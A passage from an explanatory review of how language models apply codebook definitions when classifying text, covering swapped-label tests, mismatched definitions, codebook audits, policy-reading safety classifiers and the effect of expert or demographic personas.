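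Halterman and Keith also devised a test that keeps the category names unchanged. They added a rule to the codebook saying that a category does not apply if the document discusses an elephant, and added a sentence about supporting elephants to the document. They then tried all four combinations of original and altered codebooks and documents. The label should change only when both the rule and the elephant are present, and a model passes only if it gets all four right. Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B both did poorly. Some of these failures are ordinary classification errors, because a model that mislabels the original document can't pass.

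Real codebooks contain many exclusions, which are less artificial than a rule about elephants. The codebook for party platforms, for example, excludes education from the category for expanding welfare. Mistral-7B nevertheless labelled a sentence in favour of more education funding "WELFARE_POSITIVE (or EDUCATION_POSITIVE)". It also labelled a text as a rally when the word "rally" appeared in the first sentence, although the text fitted the codebook's definition of a demonstration. Halterman and Keith found these cases by reading a sample of the model's answers under the ordinary codebook, so strange instructions can't have caused them.

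### What GPT-4's scores show

Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025) ran swap tests on GPT-4 and three smaller models in *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?*, but their conclusions are hard to reconcile. They write in the abstract that models often default to their internal representations, but they write in the discussion of the swap results that models generally prioritise the definitions in the prompt.

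In e-SNLI, the main general-purpose dataset used by Mohammadi and colleagues, the model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). The three definitions can be assigned to the three names in six ways, only one of which is correct. They measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect classification, 0 for chance and negative for worse than chance. GPT-4 scored 0.83 with the correct assignment and 0.74 on average with the five wrong ones.

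How to interpret the 0.74 depends on which answers counted as correct. GPT-4 followed the swapped definitions almost perfectly if the correct answer was the name now attached to the right definition, but mostly ignored them if it was the dataset's original label.

Mohammadi and colleagues never state this outright, but the second reading fits their paper much better. They say they compared the model's predictions with the ground truth, and they mention no adjustment for the swap. They also open with an example in which Llama-3 returns the name that now has the definition of "neutral". They call this a misclassification, but it would be correct if they had adjusted the reference labels.

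One can work out what the original labels imply for a model that fully follows the definitions. Assume that the three categories are equally common, as they were in GPT-4's sample, and that the model makes no errors of its own. In three of the five wrong assignments, two definitions trade places and the third stays put. The model then agrees with the original labels a third of the time, for a coefficient of 0. In the other two, all three definitions move, so it never agrees, for a coefficient of −0.5. The average is

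(3 × 0 + 2 × (−0.5)) / 5 = −0.2.

A model that followed the definitions, but made as many errors as GPT-4 did with the correct ones and made them evenly, would average 0.83 × (−0.2), or about −0.17, while a model that ignored the definitions would stay at 0.83. GPT-4's average fell to 0.74, about a tenth of the way from 0.83 to −0.17. The definitions had some effect, as the discussion section suggests, but the abstract's description is much closer to the result on this task.

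GPT-4's score fell more on the specialised tasks, from 0.35 to 0.17 for posts about mental health and from 0.42 to 0.27 for hate speech. Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that definitions matter more in specialised areas, which agrees with the evidence on prompt detail. But a lower score could mean that GPT-4 followed the new definitions or that the definitions confused it. To tell which happened, researchers would need to count the answers that match the moved definition, as Mishra and colleagues did.

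The wording of the definitions may also be flawed. Mohammadi and colleagues give "if neither entailment nor contradiction hold" as the standard definition of neutral. Four of the five wrong assignments move that definition to another name. Attached to "entailment", it would define entailment as a case where there is no entailment. If the test used this wording, nobody could have followed it consistently, and a good annotator would also have ignored it.

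An earlier experiment suggests that sentence pairs like these are especially hard. In *Instruction-following Evaluation through Verbalizer Manipulation*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2023) told models to use the opposite label, such as "negative" for a positive film review. With 100 examples from each of nine datasets, an early version of GPT-4 was near chance on average. Its accuracy fell by only 5% on film reviews but by 99% on SICK, another dataset that asks whether one sentence follows from another. Letting the model reason first helped a great deal on such sentence pairs, but across all nine datasets its accuracy was still 24.3 points lower with reversed labels than with normal ones.

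The strongest models in Li and colleagues' experiment had little trouble with arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar". This fits the results with neutral codes. A capable model can attach a new meaning to a word that has no relevant meaning, but it has difficulty when the word already means something else.

### Is a swapped codebook a fair test?

A codebook that gives the name AID to threats looks like a mistake. A sensible research assistant might suspect that someone had sorted one spreadsheet column without the other, and would either ask about it or use the usual meanings. On this view, answering THREATEN is a reasonable response to a faulty instruction, and low adherence in a swap test is weak evidence of how the model treats a normal codebook.

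The model usually can't request clarification, because the prompts allow only a label in response. In a different experiment by Mohammadi and colleagues, however, GPT-4 declined to classify e-SNLI items when it was given plainly false definitions, such as one that called it a contradiction when the second sentence must be true. A refusal like this would be more useful to a researcher than a label based on a guess about what the codebook meant.

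In *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) showed people and models pairs of sentences that would normally call for a judgement about whether the second follows from the first. Some prompts instead asked another question, such as whether the sentences had many similar words. The researchers chose the pairs so that the two questions had opposite answers. People generally answered the question they were asked, while most of the models tended to answer the usual one. GPT-4 came closer to the human pattern, though its results varied a lot between prompts.

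This only partly answers the objection. A question about similar words is unusual in that setting, but it makes sense, and answering it doesn't require anyone to label a threat as "aid". None of these swap studies gave human annotators the same swapped codebook, which would be the closest comparison, so it remains possible that many people would also keep the original labels.

Other results are harder to explain as a sensible response to a faulty codebook. If GPT-4 ignored reversed labels for sentence pairs because they were an obvious mistake, it should also have ignored them for film reviews, but there it followed them almost perfectly. Similarly, a model that used the category names in their ordinary sense should do about as well as it does with names alone. But on the violence data, 65% of Mistral-7B's labels matched neither the original name nor the moved definition. It seems to have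 had no consistent way of resolving the conflict between names and definitions.

The objection weakens the swap test as a measure of how often models ignore ordinary definitions, so its exact percentages shouldn't be read that way. But a researcher who uses "riot" in a narrow technical sense still needs the model to set aside the usual meaning, even if keeping to that meaning would be reasonable in conversation. Names that fit the definitions closely are safer. Replacing the names with neutral codes is a less artificial check than swapping them. If accuracy on a labelled sample holds up with the codes, the definitions contain enough information and the model can use them, though this doesn't prove that it will use them once the familiar names are back.

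All the models in these experiments are old by the standards of late 2026. The most capable were Llama-3.3-70B and versions of GPT-4 from 2023. GPT-4 gave more human-like answers to unusual questions, and the strongest models used arbitrary labels easily, so there is reason to expect today's models to do better. However, Llama-3.3-70B failed to follow a single moved definition in 200 party-platform sentences, which is a reason to test a new model before assuming that it does better.

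## What happens when a definition differs from the model's own idea of the category?

Researchers sometimes use a familiar word somewhat more broadly or narrowly than other people do. This is more common than giving threats the name AID, as the swapped codebooks did. For example, a post that calls the other players in a game a bunch of useless idiots is offensive language if the definition covers every insult, but it isn't hate speech if the definition requires an attack on people's race, religion or similar attributes. Both definitions are sensible, and a model will have learned its own idea of online abuse in training.

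*On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) tested how models classify text when a definition differs from their own idea of the category. It used nine models, including GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and several versions of Llama and Mistral, and five datasets: two of tweets, and one each of game chat, forum comments and comments on Fox News stories. Each dataset has its own definition of what its annotators were looking for. The models labelled 1,000 texts from each dataset, first with only the category's name, then with the dataset's own definition, and then with definitions from elsewhere. They also rated their confidence from 0 to 100.

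| Definition in the prompt | What it covers | Labels changed (%) | Shift in positive labels (points) | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dataset's own | Varies | 11.3 | reference | 88.1 |
| Fox News hate speech | Threats or contempt based on identity | 17.5 | −7.2 | 90.6 |
| Twitter hate speech | Hatred or humiliation of a group | 23.1 | −12.1 | 88.1 |
| GameTox toxicity | Five listed kinds, from hate to insults | 15.4 | +0.5 | 86.5 |
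| OLID offensive language | Insults, threats and any profanity | 10.9 | +5.1 | 89.1 |
| General toxicity | Rude comments likely to drive people away | 9.2 | +8.8 | 85.0 |
| Gaming toxicity | Insults, including sarcasm and veiled ones | 13.3 | +13.1 | 88.5 |

The definitions evidently affected how the models labelled texts. The two narrow definitions lowered the share of positive labels by 7 and 12 percentage points, and the two broad ones raised it by 9 and 13. The paper is unclear about the baseline for these changes. Its methods section uses the share of texts that annotators labelled positive, but its results table uses the dataset's own definition.

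Stated confidence averaged 87.0 with the category name alone and stayed between 85 and 91 with every definition. Casanova and colleagues call this a calibration failure because they expect a model to be less sure when its instructions contradict its training. That expectation seems too strong. An annotator told that hate speech requires an attack on a group can be quite sure that "useless idiots" doesn't qualify, even if they were given the wrong codebook. The paper's discussion similarly describes confidence as certainty given the instructions. A researcher who puts the wrong definition in a prompt therefore can't count on low confidence to reveal the mistake.

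A definition can change the decision threshold, d′ or both. The paper also reports the AUC, the probability that a random positive text scores higher than a random negative one, which doesn't depend on the threshold. Adding the dataset's own definition raised average accuracy from 80.3% to 82.0%, but the AUC fell from 0.868 to 0.864. This definition therefore seems to have improved the threshold without helping the models rank the texts, although the scores probably come from stated confidence, which is a coarse scale. With the borrowed Twitter definition, the AUC was only 0.790 for six of the models, so the borrowed definition probably did more than make them stricter.

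Wrong definitions reduced accuracy surprisingly little. The Fox News dataset's definition even averaged 82.6% on the other datasets, slightly above the 82.0% average for all the datasets with their own definitions. The paper takes this as a sign that some wrong definitions suit the models better. But the first average excludes the Fox News comments, which are among the hardest texts to classify. For the six models with a breakdown by dataset, excluding those comments raises accuracy from 79.6% to 81.5% when the prompt gives only the category's name, so their absence could easily account for the difference.

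It is fairer to compare each borrowed definition with the category name alone, using the same six models and datasets. The effects then range from a loss of 3.0 points with the gaming definition to a gain of 3.0 with GameTox's. These models gained 2.2 points on average from the datasets' own definitions, so a borrowed definition can help about as much.

### Rescued and corrupted labels

A small change in accuracy can hide many changed labels. Casanova and colleagues therefore report two rates:

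rescue rate = P(right with the new prompt | wrong with the name alone)

corruption rate = P(wrong with the new prompt | right with the name alone).

With only two labels, every changed label is either a rescue or a corruption. The datasets' own definitions changed 11.3% of labels and raised accuracy by 1.7 points, and both figures cover all nine models and all five datasets. (The paper's text puts the gain at 2.2 points, which fits only the six models in its regressions.) If R is the number of texts rescued per 100 and C the number corrupted, then

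R + C = 11.3 and R − C = 1.7, so R = 6.5 and C = 4.8.

The definition spoiled about three right labels for every four wrong ones it corrected. The models started with 19.7 wrong labels and 80.3 right ones per 100. The definition corrected about 33% of the wrong labels (the rescue rate) and spoiled about 6% of the right ones (the corruption rate). Changing labels at random would make the two rates equal, so the definition carried useful information. It still spoiled nearly as many labels as it corrected because the models started with four times as many right labels as wrong ones.

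The paper's best-known figure is that prompting corrected only 34.8% of the errors made with the category name alone. Judging by the number of attempts, this figure pools eight prompts: the right definition, four labelled examples, the two together, and five definitions written for other datasets. Because those five account for more than half of the attempts, 34.8% is a poor measure of what good prompts can do in general. However, the right definition corrected a similar share, the 33% calculated above.

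A high rescue rate can also mean that a model changes its answers easily. With the category name alone, Mistral-Small-24B was right 78% of the time. With the Twitter definition, it corrected 73.7% of its errors but spoiled 21.0% of its right answers, which is about 16 texts corrected and 16 spoiled per 100.

Confident errors were the hardest to correct. The rescue rate was 51.8% when the model's stated confidence was between 60 and 70, and 20.8% when it was above 90. Six of the models were also tested within a single conversation, where they received their earlier answers with some examples, then the right definition, then a request to reconsider. They had corrected 7.5% of their errors after the first step and 18.7% after the third, compared with 33% when the definition was given in a fresh prompt. Seeing an earlier answer may therefore make a model less likely to change it. A researcher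 who revises a codebook should probably reclassify each item in a new prompt.

### Choosing a model and choosing a definition

If a definition corrects so few errors, it would help to find a model whose idea of the category is already close to the codebook's. Casanova and colleagues propose a familiarity score for this. They ask the model to describe the concept in its own words, then use an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, on both the description and the dataset's definition. If u and v are the two lists, the score is their cosine similarity,

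familiarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|),

which is closer to 1 the more alike the two texts are. They average it over six embedding models.

Across 54 pairs of model and dataset, including a sixth dataset, familiarity correlated with accuracy at +0.74. Much of this correlation comes from differences between datasets, because the forum comments had both the lowest familiarity and the lowest accuracy. Models with higher familiarity still tended to do better on the same dataset, with a partial correlation of +0.41 after controlling for those differences (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.62). Familiarity accounts for about a sixth of the remaining variation in accuracy (0.41² = 0.17). Three measures of how well the models could reproduce the datasets' texts had no positive relationship with accuracy, so memorisation is an unlikely explanation.

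The 54 pairs are weaker evidence than 54 independent observations would be, because each model contributes six of them, yet the interval is about as wide as independent observations would give. More capable models might also be better at both describing concepts and classifying texts, without the first causing the second. Cosine similarity is also an imprecise measure of where a category ends, since "insults count" and "insults do not count" are nearly the same text. The score is easy to compute and needs no labelled data, but a labelled sample tests the same thing more directly.

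The paper also concludes that careful definition design matters more than choosing a larger or more capable model, on the grounds that the choice of definition changed accuracy by 17 points and the choice of model by only 5. The 17-point difference comes from one dataset, the Fox News comments, where accuracy was 61.6% with the gaming definition and 78.4% with the Twitter one. In the other four datasets, the gap between the best and worst borrowed definitions was between 5.6 and 8.3 points.

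The figure for models, however, is an average over datasets, which evens out extremes. When both figures are averaged this way, switching between the six borrowed definitions changed a given model's accuracy by 3.8 to 8.6 points, and switching between the nine models changed accuracy under a given definition by 2.6 to 7.6 points, so the two choices mattered about equally. These definitions also describe different concepts, so the comparison shows how much accuracy is lost by using the wrong one, which is probably more than the difference between two careful wordings of the right one.

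### Wrong labels and vague rules

Some of the errors that prompting failed to correct may not be errors. If an annotator mislabelled a text, a model that labels it correctly is marked wrong, and a good definition should not change that answer. If this happened with 5 texts in every 100, and none of them were among the 6.5 errors that the definition corrected, then the models made only 14.7 real errors and the definition corrected 44% of them. With 10 such texts, it corrected 67%. Wrong reference labels would also help to explain why confident errors persist, because some of those confident answers may be right.

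Casanova and colleagues repeated the analysis on a dataset designed to reduce annotators' bias against identity groups, and found rescue rates between 25% and 38%. That bias is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the annotators may still have made ordinary mistakes. They don't report having anyone relabel the persistent errors, so how many are real errors is unknown. Some may be impossible to settle, because many of the errors made with very low confidence were single words from game chat, such as "noob" or "bot", which could be an insult or a joke.

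Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, did read the texts behind such errors. One codebook they audited covers political violence in Pakistan and has separate categories for government attacks on civilians and on armed groups. They list six similar reports of security forces attacking or destroying the houses or hideouts of suspected militants and other outlaws. The reference labels put three in each category, while Llama-3.3-70B put all six under armed groups. Three of its answers therefore counted as errors, but it's hard to see what codebook wording would have led it to the reference labels.

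Tai and Li's audit starts with the category that has the lowest F1 or the largest gap between precision and recall. A researcher reads five to ten of the mislabelled texts and decides whether the fault lies with the model, the reference label or the codebook, or whether an expert needs to set a new rule. The researcher revises the codebook only if the fault lies there. Tai and Li tested their revisions on separate texts.

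In the violence codebook, the weakest category was "Other". Its definition mostly listed what did not belong in it, and the definition of assassination included cases where "a body is found with bullet wounds", whether or not anyone had singled out the victim. Llama labelled 30% of the "Other" reports as assassinations. Tai and Li rewrote the definition of "Other" to state when it applies, and added a requirement to the assassination definition that the report show deliberate targeting. F1 for "Other" rose from 0.43 to 0.54 on the separate texts, but the overall score, macro-F1, stayed at 0.73.

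When the original definition was vague, the model seems to have relied on the category's name. Replacing all the names with codes lowered F1 for "Other" from 0.40 to 0.24 on the development sample. With the codes and the revised entries, F1 was 0.42, so the new text made up for the missing name.

Different models can also apply a vague rule differently. The second codebook sorts politicians' statements about European summits into claiming credit, sharing credit, shifting blame and merely describing. Tai and Li report that the original team's trained coders reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, while independent coders working from the published codebook reached only about 0.43. The written rules evidently leave out much of what the original coders had learned.

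One rule counted statements that Europe "must" or "should" do something as description, but other guidance allowed credit for future actions. Llama applied the "description" label too often. Tai and Li added an instruction that such statements count as description only if they credit nobody in particular, and Llama's F1 for shared credit rose from 0.59 to 0.65.

With the same codebook, Gemma-4-31B's main problem was instead that it missed many cases of shared credit. Tai and Li traced this to a gap in the codebook, which doesn't cover statements that credit both the speaker's government and the European Union. They wrote a rule for these statements. The rule raised Gemma's F1 for shared credit by 0.044, but it lowered Llama's F1 by 0.029 for shared credit and by 0.054 for claimed credit. The changes to the violence codebook, by contrast, improved both models' results on "Other". A clarification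 based on one model's mistakes may therefore need retesting before another model uses it. Tai and Li also suggest having people apply both versions of a codebook to see whether the new one is clearer to them too.

### Safety classifiers that read a policy

Online platforms face the same problem whenever they change their rules. Conventional safety classifiers learn a fixed set of harms from labelled examples, so a new rule usually requires retraining. A policy-reading classifier instead takes the written policy as input, along with the text to check. The operator can change the rules by editing the policy, provided the classifier follows the edited version.

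OpenAI released two such models, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and the smaller 20b, in October 2025. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes them as further-trained versions of its general gpt-oss models. They reason step by step about how the policy applies before giving a label, and the operator can read that reasoning, though it may include rules that aren't in the policy. OpenAI recommends them for subtle content and for developers with too few examples to train a classifier. It has also published policies on content for teenagers, written as prompts for these models.

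In OpenAI's main test, the classifier received several policies at once and scored a point only if its labels were right under all of them. The 120b model was right on 46.3% of texts and the 20b model on 43.6%, compared with 32.5% and 32.1% for the general models they came from. GPT-5-thinking, a much larger model, reached 43.2%. These scores look low partly because the test is strict. If a classifier was right 86% of the time on each of five policies and its errors were independent, it would get all five right only 47% of the time. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can do better, and that reasoning is slow and costly for a large platform.

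Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) tested how well these and other models handle unfamiliar policies in *SafePyramid*. They wrote three policies for each of 1,000 conversations between a user and a chatbot. The first has about 16 rules. The second adds exceptions and conditions, bringing the total to about 29. The third has about 33 rules that use an invented framework and concepts, so a model can't rely on prior knowledge. A model had to name exactly the rules that the conversation broke, usually five to seven. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each model got the whole list right.

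| Model and method | Separate rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5 | 42.3 | 8.0 |
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0 | 35.3 | 12.9 |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8 | 51.5 | 12.1 |

When rules depended on each other, OpenAI's classifier almost never got the whole list right. It recovered most of the loss when it judged one rule at a time with the relevant parts of the policy already gathered, so its main difficulty there was apparently keeping track of the whole document. This doesn't explain the low scores on invented frameworks, where both models did badly with either method. A definition that shares nothing with a model's prior concepts seems much harder to apply than one that adjusts a familiar idea.

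The exact-match scores probably understate the models' ability, because other language models set the reference labels. Experts who reviewed a sample agreed with over 90% of the labels. If 1% of the labels for single rules were wrong, and the errors were independent, a perfect classifier would match all 33 labels only 72% of the time.

High accuracy under one policy doesn't show that a classifier will change its labels when the policy changes. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), a test for image classifiers, pairs two policies that require opposite labels for the same image and gives credit only if both answers are right, so a classifier that ignores the policy scores zero. The same design would also suit text classifiers.

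*LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) made a similar change to written policies by deleting only the rule that a text broke, so that the right answer became "safe". Qwen3-4B, a small general model, switched to "safe" in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a model trained to read policies, switched in only 36%. That training may have taught it what usually counts as a violation, much as fine-tuning on a fixed codebook seems to teach a model the usual labels.

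Models respond more reliably to a change in strictness. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) asked five models to judge 200 records of AI agents at work under a strict policy and then a lenient one. The lenient policy used phrases such as "clear and significant violations" where the strict one had "any violation". Of the 516 verdicts that changed, all but one went from unsafe to safe. But the share of verdicts that changed ranged from 32% for Claude Haiku to 71% for DeepSeek-V3.2, with the newer GPT-5.6-sol at 59%. This variation would be expected if each model has its own idea of a "significant" violation.

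A model can give inconsistent answers even when a policy sets an exact limit. In one case, *Jev-Guard* (2026) cut the time a policy allowed a company to keep certain data from 90 days to 30. The model correctly changed its safety verdict on a request to keep the data for 90 days from safe to unsafe, but it still classified the request as complying with the policy.

Newer training methods are designed to keep a classifier from learning fixed answers. *SingGuard* (2026) trains on the same item under several edited policies, with a new correct label each time, so the model can't succeed by memorising which items are unsafe. *AdaGuard* (2026) gives each rule an identifier that has meaning only within the current policy. Its 4-billion-parameter model was right 89.3% of the time on one test of user-written policies and 71.8% on another. Those figures measure accuracy under the policies supplied,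 so an operator who plans to edit a policy should also test items whose correct label changes with the edit.

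## Does assigning the model a role change how it classifies?

Researchers add a role line such as "You are an expert political scientist" in the hope that the model will fill in what such a person would know, since the line itself does not define a category's boundaries. Anglin and colleagues explain that a researcher may not know which details of a task to spell out, but usually knows what kind of person could do it well. One of the roles they tried for negative core beliefs was "a caring and brilliant therapist".

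People assign roles for two purposes, and evidence about one is of little use in judging the other. An expert role is meant to make the labels more accurate. A demographic or political persona is meant to make the model label texts as a particular group of people would. This matters for questions on which annotators often disagree, such as whether a post is hateful.

### Expert roles and multiple-choice questions

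The advice to assign roles is almost as old as ChatGPT. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) mentions a popular Reddit guide from June 2023 that included the formula "Act as a", followed by a role. It also reviews 21 papers that used personas to improve performance. Fifteen tested only OpenAI's models, and some included no prompt without a persona for comparison.

Larger tests did not show that roles reliably improve accuracy. In *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (2024), Zheng and colleagues tried 162 roles on factual questions and found no reliable benefit. In December 2025, Basil and colleagues tested six models on GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, two sets of difficult multiple-choice questions, and found that expert personas generally did not improve accuracy.

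Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) found in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* that accuracy on MMLU fell from 71.6% without a role to 68.0% with a very short expert role and 66.3% with a long one. They used open models such as Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, which are small and old by the standards of late 2026.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues got more encouraging results with nine open models on 27 tasks that test knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Giving the model an expert role helped or made no significant difference in 78–100% of the tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert. Llama-3.1-70B gained the most, improving on 10 of the 27 tasks and getting significantly worse on none when its role matched the specific field of each question. But Gemma-2-27B got worse on six tasks and better on only three when given the role of a very narrow expert.

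They also gave the models personas with irrelevant details, such as a name or a favourite colour. In the worst case, accuracy fell by almost 30 percentage points. For each task, they reported the lowest score in a group of such personas, so chance alone would produce some small losses. But chance can't plausibly explain a loss of almost 30 points, since even the smallest task had 200 questions. The remedies they tried worked only for the largest models.

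These exam results may apply only partly to classification. Each exam question has its own options, and the model has to recall a fact or work out an answer, whereas in classification the options stay the same and a good codebook supplies most of what the model needs. A role that interferes with recall should therefore do little harm when the prompt includes the definitions, as with the levels of strategic thinking in the voting game. It might do more harm when the model relies on what it already knows, as it seems to do with promises. A role could also help in a way that wouldn't show up in exam results. A chat message about voting blue is harder to place than a chemistry question, so any hint about the setting might be useful.

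Roles do change how longer answers read. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o mini answered 1,140 open-ended questions with and without expert roles, and another model scored the answers from 1 to 5. A general expert role raised the average score for depth of expertise from 3.64 to 3.82 and lowered the score for clarity from 4.90 to 4.72. The accuracy score stayed at 4.05. Roles chosen to fit each question had larger effects on depth and clarity but didn't improve accuracy either. They made answers to requests for advice slightly better and explanations of concepts somewhat worse.

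When a classifier returns one word, a role can't add depth or clarity, so only accuracy matters. The depth that roles add to longer answers may help explain why so many people believe roles work, because readers can easily mistake an answer that sounds like an expert's for a more accurate one.

### Role lines in classification prompts

Çelebi and Penczynski ran the most direct test of a role line as part of their experiments on promises and strategic thinking. Their usual prompt opens by naming the setting, such as a coordination game, and giving the model a role, such as a behavioural economist with expertise in the relevant theory. They compared prompts that included the setting, the role, or both with prompts that included neither. These three comparisons, repeated for three tasks, make nine for each model and level of prompt detail. The table shows how many of the nine were significant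 at their strict level of p < 0.001.

| Model | Minimal prompt: better | Minimal prompt: worse | Full codebook: better | Full codebook: worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT 5.4-nano | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With the full codebook, the role alone had no significant effect on any of the four models. The domain sentence alone raised GPT 5.4's accuracy by 2.9 points on promises and 3.6 points on the coordination games. With both the role and the domain sentence, the gain on promises was 2.8 points, and the difference on the coordination games was no longer significant.

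The domain sentence helped even though the full codebook already describes the game. Çelebi and Penczynski suggest that it gives the model a keyword to anchor on. With the minimal prompt, they attribute the gains of the smallest model, Qwen 3.5 9B, to the domain sentence, which adds information the prompt otherwise lacks. But the larger Qwen model got worse in four of its nine comparisons, so researchers can't assume that a domain sentence will improve a minimal prompt.

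A significance level as strict as p < 0.001 can let small effects go unnoticed. Suppose that adding the role changed whether the model was right on 8% of the messages, which is 120 of the 1,494 in the promise task. If b of these became right and c became wrong, McNemar's test uses

(b − c)² / (b + c),

which has to exceed about 10.8 for p < 0.001. The difference between b and c would then have to be at least 36 messages, or 2.4 points of accuracy. In the voting game, which has only 493 messages, it would have to be about 4.2 points. With the more usual level of p < 0.05, the limits would be about 1.4 and 2.5 points. The experiment therefore rules out a large benefit from the role on these tasks but not a benefit of a point or two.

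Results on political texts are less consistent. McLaren, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Magic Words or Methodical Work?*, tested six open models with 20 to 72 billion parameters on four tasks. The models judged how far speakers in the Council of the European Union approved of a proposal, how close or distant climate change seemed in speeches to the European Parliament, whether newspapers were positive about the American economy, and the topic of speeches in New Zealand's parliament. The prompts already contained definitions and examples. Adding a line beginning "You are an expert political scientist and data annotator" raised performance in some cases and lowered it in others, with no dependable pattern.

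Some of that variation is probably noise. McLaren and colleagues ran the models at their default settings, with temperatures from 0.6 to 1.0, so labels would have changed somewhat even between two runs of the same prompt. Some scores in the climate task also depend on very few sentences. Only 10.8% of its 1,037 sentences mention environmental impacts, and only about 40% of those describe a specific impact. That leaves about 45 sentences for judging whether the impact is near or far, so a few changed labels could move that score a lot. This noise makes the role's average effect hard to estimate, but it is no reason to think the benefit is large.

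### When a role makes up for a poor prompt

Anglin and colleagues found no significant gain from adding a persona to the worst and best of 50 prompts for each psychological construct they studied. The table shows how much F1 rose or fell when the prompts contained no demonstrations.

| Construct | GPT-4, worst prompt | GPT-4, best prompt | Llama 3.3, worst prompt | Llama 3.3, best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
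| Gratitude | +0.04 | +0.02 | +0.02 | −0.02 |
| Negative core beliefs | +0.04 | −0.01 | +0.10 | −0.01 |
| Positive meaning making | +0.01 | 0.00 | +0.08 | +0.03 |

Adding a role to the bad prompts raised all six scores, by 0.05 on average. With the best prompts, the average change was close to zero. If each score were equally likely to rise or fall, all six would rise by chance one time in 64. The evidence is weaker than that because both models labelled the same texts, so the six changes aren't independent, but a small benefit for bad prompts still seems more likely than none.

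However, the persona itself may not have caused the improvement. The therapist role also tells the model to determine whether a client holds negative core beliefs, and another role describes a psychologist who studies these beliefs in clients' writing. Both restate the task and name the construct, which could improve results from a badly worded prompt even if the persona itself had no effect. Unlike Anglin and colleagues, Çelebi and Penczynski separated the domain sentence from the role, and on well-specified prompts only the domain sentence had a significant benefit.

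The best result for an expert persona comes from *Fane at SemEval-2025 Task 10* (2025), an entry in a yearly series of language-processing competitions. GPT-4o read news articles and classified how they portrayed a person or organisation, choosing both a main role (protagonist, antagonist or innocent) and a finer one, such as deceiver. The expert persona raised the share of fully correct answers from 36% to 44% when the model saw only the sentences that mentioned the person or organisation and chose the two roles in separate steps.

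That was the largest gain in nine set-ups, which differed in how much of the article the model saw and whether it worked in one step or two. The share rose in six set-ups, fell in two and stayed the same in one, for an average gain of about 0.02. Adding definitions of the labels raised it by less than 0.01 on average, so the persona did at least as well as the definitions here. This exception to the general pattern may be related to the label names, which are everyday words like "corrupt".

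The 0.44 also overstates how well the method works, because it is the highest of many scores on the development set, the texts used for trying out prompts. A version of the system refined after these experiments scored 0.349 on the official test set. The test texts may have been harder, but some of the difference is probably luck from picking the best result.

### Personas for judgements on which people disagree

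Accuracy is a less useful measure when annotators disagree for good reasons. Someone from the group that a post mocks may find it hateful, while someone else sees it as a crude joke. A researcher might want to know how these people's labels would differ, and giving the model a persona looks like a cheap way to find out.

In *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning*, Yang, Hechtbauer and colleagues (2026) gave three models 21 personas, each defined by one attribute, such as age, religion or political view. The models classified 500 social media posts as normal, offensive or hate speech. The prompt told them to reason in character before answering and never to break character. The table shows how well personas within a group agreed, measured by Krippendorff's alpha.

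| Personas differ in | GPT-OSS-120B | Mistral-Medium | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.61 |
| Loneliness | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| Religion | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| Education | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.52 |
| Race | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Gender | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| Political view | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.52 |

Agreement among Mistral-Medium's political personas was 0.57, compared with 0.83 or above for its other groups. Ordinary variation between runs can't account for that gap. GPT-OSS-120B's political personas also had the lowest agreement of its groups, but the difference was small.

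Qwen3-32B's results are harder to interpret because its personas disagreed about as much over loneliness as over politics. The model may have been responding to every attribute, or its labels may have varied a lot from run to run at the default settings. Measuring how well repeated runs of a single persona agree would help distinguish these explanations. If that agreement were also around 0.6, the persona would explain little of the disagreement.

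Yang and colleagues write in their abstract that personas improved the classification of hate speech, but their results by model are more mixed. Mistral-Medium performed better with most personas than with none, Qwen3-32B performed worse with every persona, and GPT-OSS-120B changed least.

In one quoted example, a post seems to mock white South Africans. The persona with no formal education and the left-wing persona called it offensive, while the right-wing persona called it normal. The persona with higher education leaned towards labelling it hate speech because it targets a protected group. The written reasoning also differed in style, and was much easier to read when the persona had no formal education. Stereotypes would predict differences like these, so the example doesn't show that real people with those backgrounds would label the post this way.

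Yang and colleagues tested that on sentiment in film reviews and on commonsense questions, using labels from six groups of real annotators who had given their age and ethnicity. They gave the models matching personas, such as a 25-year-old Caucasian man, and checked whether the models' labels moved closer to those of the matching group. The effects were very small. Personas always made Qwen3-32B worse, and agreement with older African American annotators fell most. The models agreed best with older annotators, with or without a persona.

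These groups probably differ more on other tasks than on sentiment and commonsense questions, so this experiment is a weak test of what personas can do with hate speech. But a researcher needs evidence that a persona agrees with a group of annotators before using it in their place, and this experiment provided none.

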